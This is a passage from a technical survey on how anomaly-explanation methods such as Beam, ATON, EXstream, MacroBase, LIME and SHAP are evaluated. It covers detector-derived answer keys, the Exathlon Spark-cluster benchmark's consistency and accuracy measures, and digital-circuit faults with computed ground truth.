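| RefOut | one anomaly | scores the point in 100 random subspaces and looks for features whose presence raises the score |
| LookOut | all anomalies together | scores every subspace of a given size and picks a set in which each anomaly scores highly somewhere |
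| HiCS | all anomalies together | looks for groups of correlated features, then ranks them with a detector |

Myrtakis and colleagues combined each method with LOF, an isolation forest and Fast ABOD, making twelve combinations. Fast ABOD measures the angles at a point between pairs of its nearest neighbours. If the point is at the edge of the data, its neighbours lie in similar directions, so the angles vary little.

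Each combination returns a ranked list of subspaces. For an anomaly p with a set R of correct subspaces, the average precision is

AP(p) = (1/|R|) × Σₖ P@k × rel(k)

where P@k is the share of the first k subspaces that are correct, and rel(k) is 1 if the subspace in position k is correct and 0 otherwise. If the only correct subspace comes first, the score is 1, and if it comes fourth, the score is 0.25. If there are two correct subspaces, in positions 1 and 4, the score is (1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The mean average precision (MAP) is the average over all the anomalies.

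A subspace counts only if it matches the answer exactly, so {requests, temperature} would score zero for the web server even though one of its two features is correct. On the other hand, the researchers specified how many features each explanation should contain, which an analyst with a new anomaly would not know.

### More features, and the effect of the detector

On the synthetic table with 14 features, RefOut, LookOut and HiCS all achieved the best possible MAP when combined with LOF, whatever the size of the planted group. The two methods that explain one anomaly at a time, Beam and RefOut, then failed on more of the groups as the tables grew:

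| Features | Planted groups | Anomalous rows | Largest groups Beam or RefOut could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 2% | 5 features |
| 23 | 7 | 3.4% | 4 features |
| 39 | 12 | 5.9% | 4 features |
| 70 | 22 | 10% | 3 features |
| 100 | 31 | 14.3% | 3 features |

Beam found the planted pairs in tables of every width because it scores all pairs. Larger groups are harder to find because Beam can discard pairs before it scores any triples. It keeps all 91 pairs in a table with 14 features, but a table with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and Beam drops 98% of them. If an anomaly looks normal in every pair, as in the example with three yeses, Beam may drop the pairs that lead to the answer.

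The detector affects which pairs the search keeps. LOF suits the clustered anomalies in these tables, and RefOut worked best with it. But on the 23-feature table, Beam did better with Fast ABOD or an isolation forest. Although LOF was best at recognising the complete group, these two separated anomalies from normal points slightly better in the early stages of the search.

The wider tables also contain a larger share of anomalies, so the number of features may not be the only reason for the decline. The extra anomalies seem to have worsened LookOut's results. A point that stands out in two features often still stands out when LookOut adds two irrelevant ones, and many such points can crowd out the few anomalies that need four features. A later paper, *AIDA* (2022), reports accurate explanations of anomalies hidden in two or three features even among an extremely large number of irrelevant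 ones, so having many features does not necessarily make a method fail when only a few are relevant.

HiCS did best on the wider synthetic tables, with either LOF or Fast ABOD. It searches for correlated features, and its creators had planted the anomalies in these tables in correlated features. Its score dipped on the 39-feature table, where some groups of four features were not strongly correlated, and it did poorly on all three real tables. Tables with planted anomalies can therefore favour a method whose assumptions match how the anomalies were planted, even though no detector was used to choose the relevant features.

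Computing time also limited the comparison. Scoring one subspace took about 0.05 seconds with LOF and 2 seconds with Fast ABOD. To explain 100 anomalies in a 70-feature table, using five features per explanation, Beam has to score about 2.2 million subspaces. This would take roughly 31 hours with LOF and 51 days with Fast ABOD. Myrtakis and colleagues left out the slowest combinations.

### A perfect score from the detector that set the answers

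On the real tables, Beam with LOF had a MAP of 1 for explanations of every size. LookOut with LOF found almost all the correct subspaces. Both methods did much worse with the other two detectors, and RefOut did badly with all three.

Beam with LOF was almost certain to get a perfect score on pairs, because the correct answer is the pair with the highest LOF score, and Beam computes the LOF score of every pair and ranks the highest first. The result for three and four features is more informative, because Beam skips many of those subspaces but still finds the same subspaces as an exhaustive search.

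The lower scores with an isolation forest do not show that its explanations were worse, because it may have ranked a different subspace higher in which the point stands out just as clearly. *Interpreting Data Anomalies* (Myrtakis, 2020), a thesis on the same experiments, explains that the detectors' settings were chosen so that each detector could identify every anomaly in its correct subspace. But an isolation forest can identify an anomaly in the correct subspace without ranking that subspace first.

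### Answers from three detectors

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the dependence on a single detector in *Beyond Outlier Detection*. They needed to know the relevant features in twelve real datasets to test ATON, a neural network that learns to separate an anomaly from normal points and then calculates how much each feature contributed.

Xu and colleagues rejected an earlier test, which *Contextual Outlier Interpretation* (2017) used for a method called COIN. That test adds columns of random noise to a table and treats all the original columns as correct. They object that the noise is easy to recognise because it does not correlate with anything. The test also can't show which of the original columns matter.

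Like the procedure that Panjei and colleagues questioned, the team's procedure takes as the answer the subspace in which the anomaly stands out most. But the team ran the search separately with an isolation forest, COPOD and HBOS, so each anomaly has three answers. COPOD measures how extreme each value is, and HBOS uses a histogram of each feature to measure how rare each value is. The team published all three sets of answers and, on its code page, *outlier interpretation*, invites other researchers to use them.

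To keep the search manageable, the team first used principal component analysis to reduce any table with more than 15 features to 10. This replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them, so on those tables a method is scored on whether it identifies the right mixtures. In the clinic, such an answer might be "0.6 × height + 0.5 × weight − 0.3 × age is unusual", and a nurse could not tell from it which field to check.

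ATON had the best average precision, at 0.68, followed by SHAP at 0.54, COIN at 0.48 and LIME at 0.47. Precision here is the share of the named features that are in the answer, when each method names as many features as the answer contains. The results for two of the datasets show how much depends on the detector that set the answers:

| Dataset | Answers from | ATON | SHAP | LIME | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
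| Pima | Isolation forest | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Pima | COPOD | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Pima | HBOS | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Optdigits | Isolation forest | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Optdigits | COPOD | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optdigits | HBOS | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

On Pima, COIN ranks second when the reference answers come from the isolation forest and last with the other reference answers. On Optdigits, SHAP overtakes ATON when the reference answers come from HBOS.

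The number of features an explanation needs differs among the three detectors. On the Satimage dataset, a version of COIN found every correct feature, apparently by naming every feature in the dataset. If so, its precision equals the average share of features that are correct, which was 27% for the isolation forest, 37% for COPOD and 14% for HBOS.

### Circular answers, and the case for using them

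An explanation method has an unfair advantage if it resembles the detector that produced the answers. In the extreme case, a method that ran an isolation forest on every subspace would score perfectly against the isolation forest's answers, because it would repeat the same calculation. Its score against HBOS's answers could be much lower, even though its explanations would be the same.

The effect of a partial resemblance is harder to detect in the scores. SiNNE, another method in the comparison, measures how isolated a point is, much as an isolation forest does. With the isolation forest's answers, SiNNE's F1 score averaged 0.59 over the twelve datasets, 0.06 below the version of ATON that returns a subspace (0.65). The gap doubled to 0.12 with COPOD's answers (0.54 against 0.66), which is consistent with the resemblance helping SiNNE. But it was also 0.06 with HBOS's answers (0.49 against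 0.55), so resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

Xu and colleagues define a good explanation as a subspace in which people or detectors can easily recognise the anomaly. Under this definition, running a detector on every subspace is a reasonable, if slow, way to find the answer. Comparing a faster method's answer with this one shows how much accuracy the faster method loses, as with Beam. Using three detectors also makes it less likely that a method scores well only because it resembles one of them. ATON uses none of the three, and Xu and colleagues report that it performed best on nine of the twelve datasets across the different answers and scores.

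The defence is weaker if the detectors miss the same anomalies. COPOD and HBOS both examine features one at a time, so neither would flag the web server with 105 requests and 89% CPU use. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) tested a closely related detector, ECOD, on planted anomalies of this kind, whose individual values are nearly normal but break the correlation between features. ECOD had an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, while Diop's own detector, WAND, reached 0.91. On tables that keep their original columns, two of the three sets of answers may therefore miss the combinations of features that make an explanation worth computing.

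Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may select different subspaces and may miss the real explanation, which can take knowledge of the field to identify. Researchers could limit the problem by reporting results for each detector separately and never scoring a method against answers from the detector it uses. They could avoid detectors altogether where they can deduce the answer, as with a digital circuit that has a known fault.

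### What recent papers use

Recent papers still use answers computed by detectors. The COPOD labels in *Tab-Shapley* (2025) appear to match one of the three sets that Xu's team published. *Weighted digraph guided multi kernelized learning* (2025) scores its subspaces on seven real datasets with the same kinds of measures as Xu's team. These measures need a correct subspace for every anomaly, which real tables seldom include, so its answers probably came from a detector too.

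Other papers use different tests. *CXAD* (Davidson et al., 2025) uses datasets of faces, hate speech and criminal justice, selected because the correct explanations are clear or well known. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) presents worked examples, such as an anomaly that it traces mainly to features associated with vegetation condition. A reader can judge whether such an example is plausible but can't compare it with another method's score.

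Diop planted new anomalies in tables with 50 to 200 features, of which three or six were relevant to each anomaly. Some anomalies had unusual values in those features, while others only broke the correlation between them. The table shows how well each method ranked the relevant features above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score and 0.5 as chance:

| Method | Unusual values | Broken correlations |
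|---|---|---|
| WAND (gradient version) | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| ECOD | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| SHAP, explaining WAND | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME, explaining WAND | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Every method did much worse on broken correlations, so an average over both kinds of anomaly would depend heavily on how many of each the researcher planted. Diop broke correlations by moving a point in the direction in which the normal data vary least. WAND looks for directions in which a point is extreme, so this way of planting anomalies probably suits it, much as correlated groups suited HiCS.

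## Exathlon: known faults in a computing cluster and automated measures of explanations

For the Exathlon benchmark, published in its final form in 2021, Jacob and colleagues disturbed a working computing cluster and recorded the results. They cut off data streams, overloaded processors and made programs fail, so they knew the cause of every anomaly they introduced. These anomalies came from real faults, unlike those planted in a table, where researchers choose the relevant features. They then scored explanations automatically for length, consistency and accuracy, without a record of which features a correct explanation should contain.

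### Ninety-seven faults on a Spark cluster

The cluster ran Apache Spark, a widely used system for spreading large data-processing jobs over several computers. Ten applications analysed streams of clicks from the website of the 1998 football World Cup. In each application, a driver process coordinated the work and several executor processes carried it out on four computers. Every second, the researchers recorded 2,283 metrics: 243 from the driver, 140 from each of five executor slots, and 335 from the operating system of each computer. The record of one run, called a trace, covers about seven hours on average.

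In 59 of the benchmark's 93 traces, the researchers let the application run normally. In the other 34, they caused 97 anomalies of six types, following a practice called chaos engineering, in which companies deliberately break parts of a live system to check that it can keep working.

| Type | What the researchers did | Anomalies | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty input | sent data much faster than usual for a while | 29 | 22 minutes |
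| Bursty input until crash | kept sending data too fast until the application crashed | 7 | 35 minutes |
| Stalled input | stopped the data for about 15 minutes | 16 | 16 minutes |
| CPU contention | ran other programs that used all the processor cores of one computer | 26 | 15 minutes |
| Driver failure | made the driver fail | 9 | 1 minute |
| Executor failure | made an executor fail | 10 | 23 minutes |

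The researchers designed these faults to be visible. They avoided faults that would crash an application instantly and discarded traces in which a fault barely showed up in the data. This is reasonable for testing explanations, since no method can explain a fault that left no sign. But a method may do worse on the fainter faults that occur in everyday use. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, add that injecting faults under planned conditions produces clean labels but also strong regularities that real cloud systems don't have.

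### Labels for the time and type of each fault

Each entry in the ground-truth table identifies the application, the trace, the type of anomaly, and the start and end of two intervals. The root cause interval is when the fault was active. The extended effect interval begins when the fault ends and lasts until the application recovers or crashes. A hypothetical entry might record a stalled input in application 2, with no data from 14:00 to 14:15 and lingering effects until 14:16. The researchers worked out the extended effect interval by hand. For example, they ended it for a stalled input when the processing time returned to normal.

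The labels don't record which of the 2,283 metrics an explanation should mention. The seven fields that Jacob and colleagues list also don't include which computer or executor they disturbed. Suppose an explanation of a CPU contention anomaly is "the third computer has no idle processor time". The table confirms that the cause was CPU contention, but those fields don't show whether it happened on the third computer. In the clinic example, the file would list "unit error" as the cause but not which measurement was wrong.

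For their experiments, the researchers averaged the data over 15-second periods and reduced the metrics to 19 hand-picked features. The six features that describe executors are averages over all the active ones, so no explanation built from them can identify which executor failed. Idle processor time, however, has a separate feature for each of the four computers, so an explanation could identify an overloaded computer.

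### How Exathlon scores an explanation

Exathlon accepts explanations in any form and extracts the set of features each one uses. For example, the rule "CPU use above 90% and delay above 10 seconds" becomes {CPU use, delay}. Exathlon measures conciseness by counting the features in this set, and a lower count is better. Jacob and colleagues justify this measure by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

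Consistency measures how much the features vary from one explanation to another. To compute it, a researcher puts the features from all the explanations into one long list, keeping the repeats, and calculates the entropy of that list:

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of the list taken up by feature j. If every explanation uses the same single feature, H is 0. If they all use the same two features, each makes up half the list and H is 1. With the same three features, H is 1.58. Despite the name, a higher consistency score means the explanations are less consistent.

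Exathlon applies this formula in two ways. Stability, the local version, compares explanations of slightly different samples of one anomaly. Concordance, the global version, compares explanations of different anomalies of the same type, which may come from different runs or applications.

A long explanation has a high entropy even if it never changes, so Jacob and colleagues also define a normalized version:

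normalized consistency = 2^H / (average number of features per explanation)

The numerator is roughly the number of different features used across all the explanations. If a method always returns the same eight features, H is 3 and the normalized score is 2³/8 = 1, the best possible. If five explanations have no features in common, the score is 5.

Exathlon measures an explanation's accuracy by using it as an anomaly detector. In the local version, a method such as EXstream produces a rule from a random 80% of an anomaly's data points, and the researchers apply the rule to the other 20% and to nearby normal data. Precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous points that the rule flags. In the global version, the method builds its explanation from some anomalies of a type, and the researchers test it on others of that type. LIME returns only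 feature scores, so it gets no accuracy score.

An explanation can have a high accuracy score without matching the known reason for an anomaly. For example, a rule about slow processing might detect every period of CPU contention without mentioning the processors.

### One stalled input, explained five times by each method

Jacob and colleagues tested EXstream, MacroBase and LIME. They print the features that each method used for five samples of the same stalled input, numbered from 0 to 18:

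| Sample | EXstream | MacroBase | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 4, 7, 9, 13, 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 3, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 5, 7, 8, 14, 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 3, 5, 14, 17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 4, 11, 14, 16, 17 |
| **Average number of features** | **1** | **8.2** | **4.4** |
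| **Entropy** | **0** | **3.09** | **3.48** |
| **Normalized consistency** | **1** | **1.04** | **2.54** |

Feature 4 is the change in the number of records processed, feature 5 the change in the number received, and feature 14 the change in the processor time used by the executors. Features 0 and 2 are delays.

EXstream's list consists of feature 4 five times, so its entropy is 0 and its normalized score is 2⁰/1 = 1. MacroBase's list has 41 entries. Eight features appear five times each, and feature 6 appears once:

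H = 8 × (5/41) × log₂(41/5) + (1/41) × log₂ 41 ≈ 3.09

The normalized score is 2^3.09 (about 8.5) divided by the average explanation size of 8.2 features, or about 1.04 (1.03 in the paper). LIME's list has 22 entries and 12 different features, none of which appears in more than three of the five explanations. Its entropy is about 3.48, so its normalized score is 2^3.48 (about 11.2) divided by an average of 4.4 features, or about 2.5.

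The normalized scores match the table, in which MacroBase gave almost the same explanation every time and LIME did not. Without normalization, MacroBase looks nearly as inconsistent as LIME because its explanations are long.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, though. EXstream and MacroBase can explain an anomaly of any length, so Jacob and colleagues gave them random samples of 80% of the data points, and any two samples have about 80% of their points in common. LIME can only explain windows of a fixed length, so it was given windows that together covered the anomaly. Those windows may come from different stages of the stall. If the executors are still finishing old work in one window and idle in the next, the explanation perhaps ought to change. LIME is known to be inconsistent anyway, so this probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

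Another difference is that LIME explained the scores of an autoencoder, whereas EXstream and MacroBase compared the anomaly with the normal data just before it. Of the three detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, the autoencoder was the best at finding the full extent of an anomaly, but its median F1 score was only 0.52. Some of LIME's odd choices may therefore accurately reflect how a mediocre detector scored the data.

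### Results across the six types

The table gives the averages over all six types of anomaly. Lower is better for every row except precision and recall.

| Measure | EXstream, local | EXstream, global | MacroBase, local | MacroBase, global | LIME, local | LIME, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 2.88 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 2.28 | 3.99 | 6.10 |
| Entropy | 1.66 | 3.41 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 3.34 | 3.88 |
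| Normalized consistency | 1.42 | 3.72 | 1.39 | 2.80 | 2.60 | 2.52 |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | none | none |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.59 | none | none |

EXstream took about 0.01 seconds per explanation, MacroBase 2 seconds and LIME 245 seconds. A failed driver restarts in about 20 seconds, so LIME's explanation would arrive long after the application had recovered. The delay matters more when input arrives too fast, because the shortest crash of that kind took only eight minutes, and an engineer would have spent half of that time waiting for LIME.

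Jacob and colleagues conclude that EXstream was the most effective at keeping explanations short, because it discards features that add little. Its local explanations were the shortest on average, but MacroBase's were shorter for three of the six anomaly types. For CPU contention, MacroBase used 1.51 features on average, compared with 3.41 for EXstream. MacroBase's overall average is higher mainly because of its explanations for stalled inputs and driver failures. EXstream's small lead in stability disappears after normalization.

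#### Different anomalies of the same type

EXstream and MacroBase were much less consistent across different anomalies of the same type than across samples of one anomaly. EXstream's explanations had three features on average, but its global entropy of 3.41 means it drew on the equivalent of about 11 of the 19 features. An engineer might see one bursty input explained by memory use and the next by processor time.

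Part of this probably comes from a change to EXstream. The original method includes a step that removes features that changed at the same time as the anomaly but were unrelated to it. This step needs user annotations, which the benchmark does not have, so Jacob and colleagues left it out. The scores therefore measure a reduced version of EXstream. Jacob and colleagues also adapted MacroBase, which was designed for categories, by sorting the values of each numerical feature into bins.

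LIME's normalized score, the best in the global comparison, is misleading because it is 2^H divided by the average number of features per explanation. With 19 features, 2^H can't exceed 19, so a method that uses many features per explanation can't get a very bad score. For bursty inputs that ended in a crash, LIME used 9.29 features on average, so the worst possible score was 19/9.29, or about 2.05. LIME scored 1.93, its best global result for any anomaly type. Its entropy was 4.16, close to the maximum of 4.25, which means it used all the features almost equally often and a method that picked features at random would have scored about the same.

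#### Rules that don't transfer

Accuracy also fell from local to global explanations. The largest drop in recall was EXstream's on stalled inputs, from 0.65 to 0.18. The rules that EXstream found for two of these stalls suggest why. The first required feature 4 to be at most −3.42 on the rescaled data and the second required it to be at most −0.2279, so a value of −2 would be anomalous only under the second. Both rules mean that the application is processing too few records, but the number that counts as too few depends on how busy the application was before.

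Later work by two members of the team, Jacob and Diao (2025), supports this account. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains*, they found that normal behaviour in Exathlon shifts so much between runs that the data seem to come from different sources. A fixed threshold is therefore unlikely to work across runs. Jacob and colleagues suggest that future methods should describe the order of events, which would not require a threshold. Such a description might be "the input stopped and then the executors became idle".

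Driver failures did not follow the pattern. MacroBase's precision on them rose from 0.13 to 0.29 and its recall from 0.11 to 0.40. These anomalies last about a minute, which is four data points after averaging over 15 seconds. The local test would leave about three points for building the explanation and one for checking it, so the local scores for driver failures are probably not very reliable.

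### Two explanations that may both be right

For the stalled input, EXstream returned one feature and MacroBase returned eight or nine. Jacob and colleagues point out that both explanations may be correct. During a stall, the application receives and processes no records and uses little processor time, so the features that measure these activities are correlated. EXstream keeps one of them, whereas MacroBase keeps them all. Choosing between the two explanations is the same problem as choosing between {index} and {height, weight} for the clinic's record.

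EXstream is more concise and has a lower entropy here, but MacroBase is more accurate on stalled inputs, with a local precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.65 for EXstream. These measures do not show which features an engineer needs to see. EXstream's single feature, the number of records processed, also drops to zero when the driver fails, so an engineer who saw only that feature could not tell whether to check the data source or the driver.

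Even a rough answer key would give more information. Jacob and colleagues remark that it makes sense to a human for the numbers of records processed and received and the processor time to explain a stalled input. They did not intend this as a complete list, but it can serve as one for illustration. Scoring the five samples against these three features gives the following averages:

| Method | Share of its features in the key | Share of the key it found |
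|---|---|---|
| EXstream | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| MacroBase | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The key does not determine whether EXstream or MacroBase is better, because one is brief and the other complete, but it does show that LIME's second explanation, {3, 8, 9}, contains none of the expected features. The consistency score shows only that this explanation differs from the others. If LIME had returned {3, 8, 9} all five times, its normalized score would have been perfect.

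### A useless method with perfect scores

Suppose a program ignores the data and returns "memory use" as the explanation of every anomaly. Its explanations have one feature, so no method can be more concise. The feature never changes, so the entropy is 0 and the normalized score is 1, both for samples of one anomaly and for different anomalies of the same type. The program also takes almost no time to run. It beats the average scores of EXstream, MacroBase and LIME on all these measures, though an engineer would learn nothing from it.

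The formulas for conciseness and consistency use only the lists of features, not the data from the cluster, so they can't measure whether a list is related to the anomaly.

The formulas can even rank a useless method above a correct one. A second program might explain half of the stalled inputs by the number of records received and the other half by the number processed. Each explanation is reasonable, but the entropy is 1 and the normalized score is 2, both worse than the scores for always answering "memory use".

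Accuracy is the main safeguard because it is the only one of the three properties that depends on the data. But a program that returns only the name of a feature is exempt from it, as LIME is. A program required to supply a rule could still return one that is always true, such as "memory use is at least zero". This rule would flag every point, so its recall would be 1. If half of the test points were anomalous, its precision would be 0.5 and its F1 score 0.67. EXstream's average local precision and recall correspond to an F1 score of about 0.60. Someone comparing F1 scores could therefore prefer the always-true rule, and would have to check precision separately to see the problem.

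Jacob and colleagues don't present any single measure as sufficient, and a researcher who considers the measures together will catch many bad methods. A bad method is most likely to go undetected if it returns feature scores, because methods of that kind get no accuracy score.

#### Different explanations for different faults

In *MIXAD*, Kim, Bhaumik and colleagues (2024) changed the consistency measure in a way that catches a program that always gives the same explanation. They wanted to test their own detector's explanations on Exathlon, which they noted "lacks ground truth feature labels". They reasoned that explanations should be similar for anomalies of the same type and different for anomalies of different types, so they counted how many of the top five features each pair of anomalies had in common. A program that always returned the same five features would score 5 out of 5 for every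 pair, including the pairs that should differ.

Their small test used one application with six anomalies of one type and two of another. This gives 15 pairs within the first type, 12 across types, and only one within the second. Kim and colleagues report that their method gave more consistent explanations within a type than either of two other detectors. One of these, TranAD, had flagged every moment in the data as anomalous, so it was not a strong baseline.

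An explanation can pass this test and still be incorrect. A method could explain every bursty input by disk activity and every stalled input by memory use, and its explanations would be consistent within each type and different across types even if both were wrong. The method would at least have to tell the two faults apart, which the constant program can't do.

Exathlon's type labels would allow a more direct test of the same ability. A researcher could show people or a program only the explanation and ask which of the six types of fault had occurred. Since the most common type accounts for 29 of the 97 anomalies, an explanation that was the same for every anomaly would lead to the right answer at most 30% of the time.

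### The case for automated measures

Jacob and colleagues accept that a user study may be the best way to find out whether explanations are useful, but say that it is not always possible and "may come at a high cost". Three methods applied to 97 anomalies produce 291 explanations. If an engineer spent five minutes on each, one round of judging would take about 24 hours, not counting the repeated samples needed to measure stability. Every new method would need more judging, and its scores would be hard to compare with the old ones, as in the FICO challenge. An automated score avoids both the hours of judging and the difficulty of comparing scores.

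Exathlon's measures were also meant to work on other datasets and for many forms of explanation. The paper therefore excludes any measure that requires ground-truth features or expert inspection, which are often unavailable in complex fields. This rule is sensible for a general set of measures.

It is less convincing as a reason to leave the features unlabelled in Exathlon itself. The researchers had caused the faults, and they knew Spark well enough to choose 19 features by hand and to mark when each application recovered. A basic answer key for six types of fault and 19 features would have required 114 decisions about whether a feature was a reasonable part of the explanation. The key would have been imperfect, since CPU contention, for instance, sometimes only slowed an application and sometimes crashed its driver, and the two cases affect different metrics. But even with an imperfect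 key, the researchers could have detected a program that gave memory use as the explanation for every anomaly.

### Later use, mostly for detection

Recent papers use Exathlon mainly to test detectors. In 2025, Jacob and Diao used it to test a detector designed to cope with changes in normal behaviour between runs. Its best version reached a peak F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the best existing method. They did not score any explanations, although both had worked on the original benchmark.

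In 2026, Islam and Miranskyy ran four neural networks and an isolation forest on all of Exathlon's traces. Their study also covered only detection. They found that in some applications the test data drifted away from the training data even outside the labelled anomalies, which raised the detectors' errors on normal periods. An explanation method applied to false alarms in those periods would have to explain events that were not faults.

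Other researchers use Exathlon as part of a larger collection. Liu and Paparrizos introduced TSB-AD, a detection benchmark with 1,070 time series from 40 datasets, in *The Elephant in the Room*. According to *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025), one half of that benchmark includes 32 series derived from Exathlon, each with a single metric. One metric is enough to test whether a detector finds an anomaly, but an explanation method needs several features to choose between. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), which proposes a new detector, still uses TSB-AD. The software library TimeSeAD keeps several metrics but reduces Exathlon to the 19 features that Jacob and colleagues selected, so its users also can't tell which executor failed.

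Researchers who want to measure whether explanations are correct have reason to use datasets other than Exathlon. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares explanation methods on SWaT and MSDS because the truly anomalous variables in those datasets are known. On SWaT, the top three variables from a standard version of SHAP had a recall of 0.06, compared with 0.54 for the best new method. Exathlon's published labels don't allow this calculation. Kim and colleagues likewise used datasets with labelled features for their main results and Exathlon only for a case study.

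Stanzione and colleagues used the labels for individual metrics in SHAD, their storage-cluster benchmark, to test three detectors that were good at detecting anomalies. The detectors were barely better than chance at identifying the metrics involved.

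## Digital circuits: explanations computed from a known fault

In Exathlon, the researchers knew which faults they had caused but did not record which metrics a correct explanation should mention. For a digital circuit with a known fault, a researcher can calculate the correct explanation. A digital circuit passes inputs of 0 or 1 through gates, such as AND and OR, to produce outputs of 0 or 1. Its truth table lists the outputs for every combination of inputs.

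*Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, a 2024 paper from Ben-Gurion University in the journal *AI*, uses the truth tables of digital circuits as data. The researchers put a fault in a circuit, treat the rows whose outputs change as anomalies, and calculate which inputs explain each one.

### From a faulty gate to an answer

Suppose a machine has two safety guards, A and B, and an emergency button, C. An alarm should sound if the guards are not both closed or if somebody presses the button:

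alarm = (A NAND B) OR C

Here 1 means that a guard is closed, the button is pressed or the alarm is sounding. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A manufacturer installs an AND gate by mistake, so the alarm now sounds when both guards are closed.

| A | B | C | Correct alarm | Faulty alarm | Inputs that explain the faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C |
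| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B, C |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A, B |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none needed (normal) |

The last column comes from a concept called influence, which began in the study of voting as a measure of how often one voter decides the result. For a function f whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, the influence of input i is the probability, over all rows x, that flipping the input changes the output:

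influence of i = P[f(x) ≠ f(x with input i flipped)]

In the faulty alarm, flipping C changes the output in six of the eight rows, so its influence is 0.75. Flipping A changes the output only when B is 1 and C is 0, which is two rows in eight, so its influence is 0.25. B is symmetric with A, so its influence is also 0.25. C therefore ranks first, and A and B tie for second.

That ranking is global. To explain a single row, the team works backwards from the output through the faulty circuit. At each gate, it looks for the smallest sets of incoming values that would change the gate's output if flipped. In the table's second row, the OR gate receives 0 from the AND gate and 0 from the button, and flipping either changes the output, so both are kept. The AND gate receives 0 from A and 1 from B, and only flipping A changes its output. The answer is therefore {A, C}. In the first row, flipping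 one guard doesn't change the AND gate's output but flipping both does, so the answer includes both guards.

### Four circuits and three explanation methods

The benchmark has four real circuit designs. The smallest, C17, has five inputs and six NAND gates, and the largest, 74181, is an arithmetic unit with 14 inputs and 16,384 rows in its truth table. The team made four faulty versions of each circuit by negating one gate at a time.

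The detector is a lookup program that imitates an autoencoder. It stores the link between the original truth table and the faulty one and flags the outputs that differ. It has no training errors, so it cannot distort an explanation method's results the way a poor detector would.

The team tested LIME and two ways of estimating SHAP scores, Kernel SHAP and Sampling SHAP. Each method ranked the features, and the team compared the ranking with the calculated answer using three measures. Suppose the answer is {A, C} and a method ranks B first, C second and A third. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct feature, or 0.5. The average precision, defined in the section on tables, is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.58. R-precision is the share of correct features among the top two, because the answer contains two features. One of them is correct, so the score is 0.5.

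The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, mean average precision and mean R-precision, in that order:

| Circuit | Inputs | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 5 | 0.92, 0.86, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.60, 0.51 |
| 74182 | 9 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.71, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.57, 0.45 |
| 74283 | 9 | 0.89, 0.63, 0.68 | 0.89, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.74, 0.53, 0.50 |
| 74181 | 14 | 0.86, 0.48, 0.63 | 0.82, 0.37, 0.69 | 0.20, 0.14, 0.12 |

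Both SHAP methods usually ranked a correct feature at or near the top, even on the largest circuit, but they often ranked the other correct features much lower. LIME did significantly worse than both.

The scores are somewhat optimistic. All three methods need a sample of reference rows, and the team chose the sample size that scored best against the known answers, which an engineer with a new anomaly could not do. The paper also gives no scores for random rankings. On a circuit with five inputs, a random ranking has an expected R-precision of 0.4 if the answer contains two of the inputs, so LIME's 0.51 on C17 may not be much better than chance.

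To test robustness, the team added two, four or six columns that have no effect on the circuit, and computed

ELA = (100 − Aₓ) / A₀

where A₀ is the R-precision, in percent, without the extra columns and Aₓ is the R-precision with x of them. Lower is better, but a method that the columns don't affect at all still gets a score above zero. If it stays at 80%, its score is 20/80, or 0.25. On C17, LIME scored 0.96 to 1.04 and Kernel SHAP about 0.24, which makes LIME look far less robust. But LIME would have scored about 0.98 if its R-precision had simply stayed at 51%. The extra columns did matter on 74182, where LIME's score of 2.2 with four or six of them implies that its R-precision fell from about 45% to almost zero. These conversions are approximate, because the team used different sample sizes for the two tests.

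### Why the alarm sounded and why that was wrong

In the row where both guards are closed and nobody presses the button, the benchmark's answer is {A, B}, because opening either guard would silence the alarm. But opening a guard would not make the row normal, since the alarm should sound when a guard is open. Pressing the button (C) would make it normal, because both the correct and the faulty alarm would then sound. In all four anomalous rows, whether the fault shows depends only on C. The benchmark's answer therefore explains why the alarm sounded but not why the row is anomalous, which is explained by {C}, a set that shares no inputs with {A, B}.

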